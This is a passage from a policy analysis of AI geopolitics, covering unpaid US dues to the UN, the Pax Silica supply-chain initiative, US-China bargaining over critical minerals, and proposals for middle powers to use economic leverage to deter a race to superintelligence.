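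Unpaid US dues have done wider damage. The United States is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget, and in early 2026 the UN said the country owed about $2.2 billion. The General Assembly had already approved a 2026 budget about 7% smaller than the previous year's. A majority of member states can still create new AI bodies, but the UN has less money to run them, so they depend more on voluntary donors.

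Bilateral deals have given Washington access to resources that a coalition might have withheld. Under a partnership signed in December 2025, Congo gives American investors the first chance to bid on designated mineral projects, according to Associated Press' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026). Congo gains an alternative to its Chinese buyers, which probably helps it get better terms. But this weakens any African minerals coalition, because the largest cobalt producer has already promised one side first access to some of its best projects.

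The most ambitious countermove is Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative that had 24 signatories by June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. At least ten belong to the G77: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, India, Panama, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. India and the Emirates are also in BRICS. The initiative is not binding. According to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, the Philippines expects it to bring an industrial hub in a special economic zone that its government still has to develop.

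India's accession to Pax Silica closely followed the pattern of threat and offer. The American ambassador announced in January 2026 that India would be invited, as IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* reports. India joined in February, while it was chairing BRICS, and Washington agreed to cut its tariff on Indian goods to 18%.

On 15 November 2026 ten Pax Silica participants, including India, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed to reduce "excessive dependencies" through trusted suppliers and to coordinate against economic coercion and supply disruptions. In the model's terms, they are helping to reduce the loss that others can impose. Nine days later, India and Qatar voted for Russia's UN draft against the monopolisation of AI. They faced no penalty for the vote and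 kept their place in the American supply chain.

China has the most leverage of any country not aligned with the United States, and it bargains for itself. After it expanded its rare earth curbs in October 2025, Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. This counts as constraint if the test is whether a dominant state acted differently, and it is a clearer case than anything the G77 has achieved on AI. But the agreement covered Chinese companies and did not address developing countries' access to chips.

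China and the United States have continued to bargain. On 9 November 2026, Beijing extended its pause on the rare earth curbs until 10 January (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). Two weeks later, days after new American restrictions on AI technology, it extended a similar pause on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January (BOL News, *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*). The relief was for American buyers, and it was unclear whether Japan would receive any for rare earths.

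In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to hold a bilateral dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi have met three times this year and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The dialogue may reduce the danger of an accident between the two powers, which would benefit everyone. But it leaves out the other 133 members of the G77 and gives China a reason to save its leverage for its own negotiations.

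The coalitions have had little to offer in return. Chatham House suggests that groups of countries pool computing resources and expertise, and points to Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Unlike declarations, benefits reserved for members would make staying in a coalition more valuable. Brazil's projects are tiny compared with what American and Chinese companies can provide, but a coalition would need to make offers of this kind.

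### Proposals to deter a race to superintelligence

Some researchers want weaker countries to use their economic leverage to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. In 2025, Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on this risk, drafted an agreement for middle powers, countries with some economic or military weight but no leading AI companies. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If a country continued dangerous research outside a system of inspections, members would jointly impose penalties, escalating from stricter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence against the research programme.

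The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. This partly solves the problem of mistrust, because no country would have to bear the costs of confrontation before the group was large enough to matter. Without China, the G77 would easily meet the population threshold but would probably fall just short on GDP at market exchange rates. It would need at least one rich partner, such as the European Union.

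In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht calls the plan honest about what deterrence would require, but politically impossible. He describes it as an all-in strategy with "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". Those rewards are the model's second condition, and they would be greatest when the coalition was close to succeeding. The drafters would counter them with heavy penalties for leaving, but countries would have to accept those penalties before the danger was obvious to their voters.

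A government that expected to reach superintelligence within a few years, and to gain lasting dominance from it, might accept almost any temporary economic loss. The coalition would then have to rely on force instead of economic pressure. Force would be hard to justify as self-defence, because the UN Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs and few governments would accept that training an AI model is one. It would also be dangerous, because both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

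Forethought proposes that middle powers bargain for access instead of trying to stop the race. They would help the United States compete with China in return for guaranteed access to the best American models, and could supply China instead if Washington refused. National governments would accept this more readily than an effort to stop the race because each one gets something for itself. However, the threat to supply China is hard to believe, at least from American allies. The Asia Research Institute commentary *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that old alliances and deep mistrust of Beijing lead middle powers to align with Silicon Valley first. Many developing countries have fewer such ties, so their threat to turn to China would be more credible, but they have less to supply.

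Other proposals start with the two leading powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China form the first executive council and that the number of parties stay small so the agreement can adapt quickly. Countries with significant power or particular leverage over AI could join later. Most of the G77 would have no say in the rules at first, although its members would share the risk.

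The countries with the most direct leverage over American AI are those that make chips and chipmaking machines, mainly Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. None of them belongs to the G77, BRICS or the African Union. Leicht accepts that their leverage is real but says using it would be "economically suicidal". The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have signed up to Pax Silica, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles.
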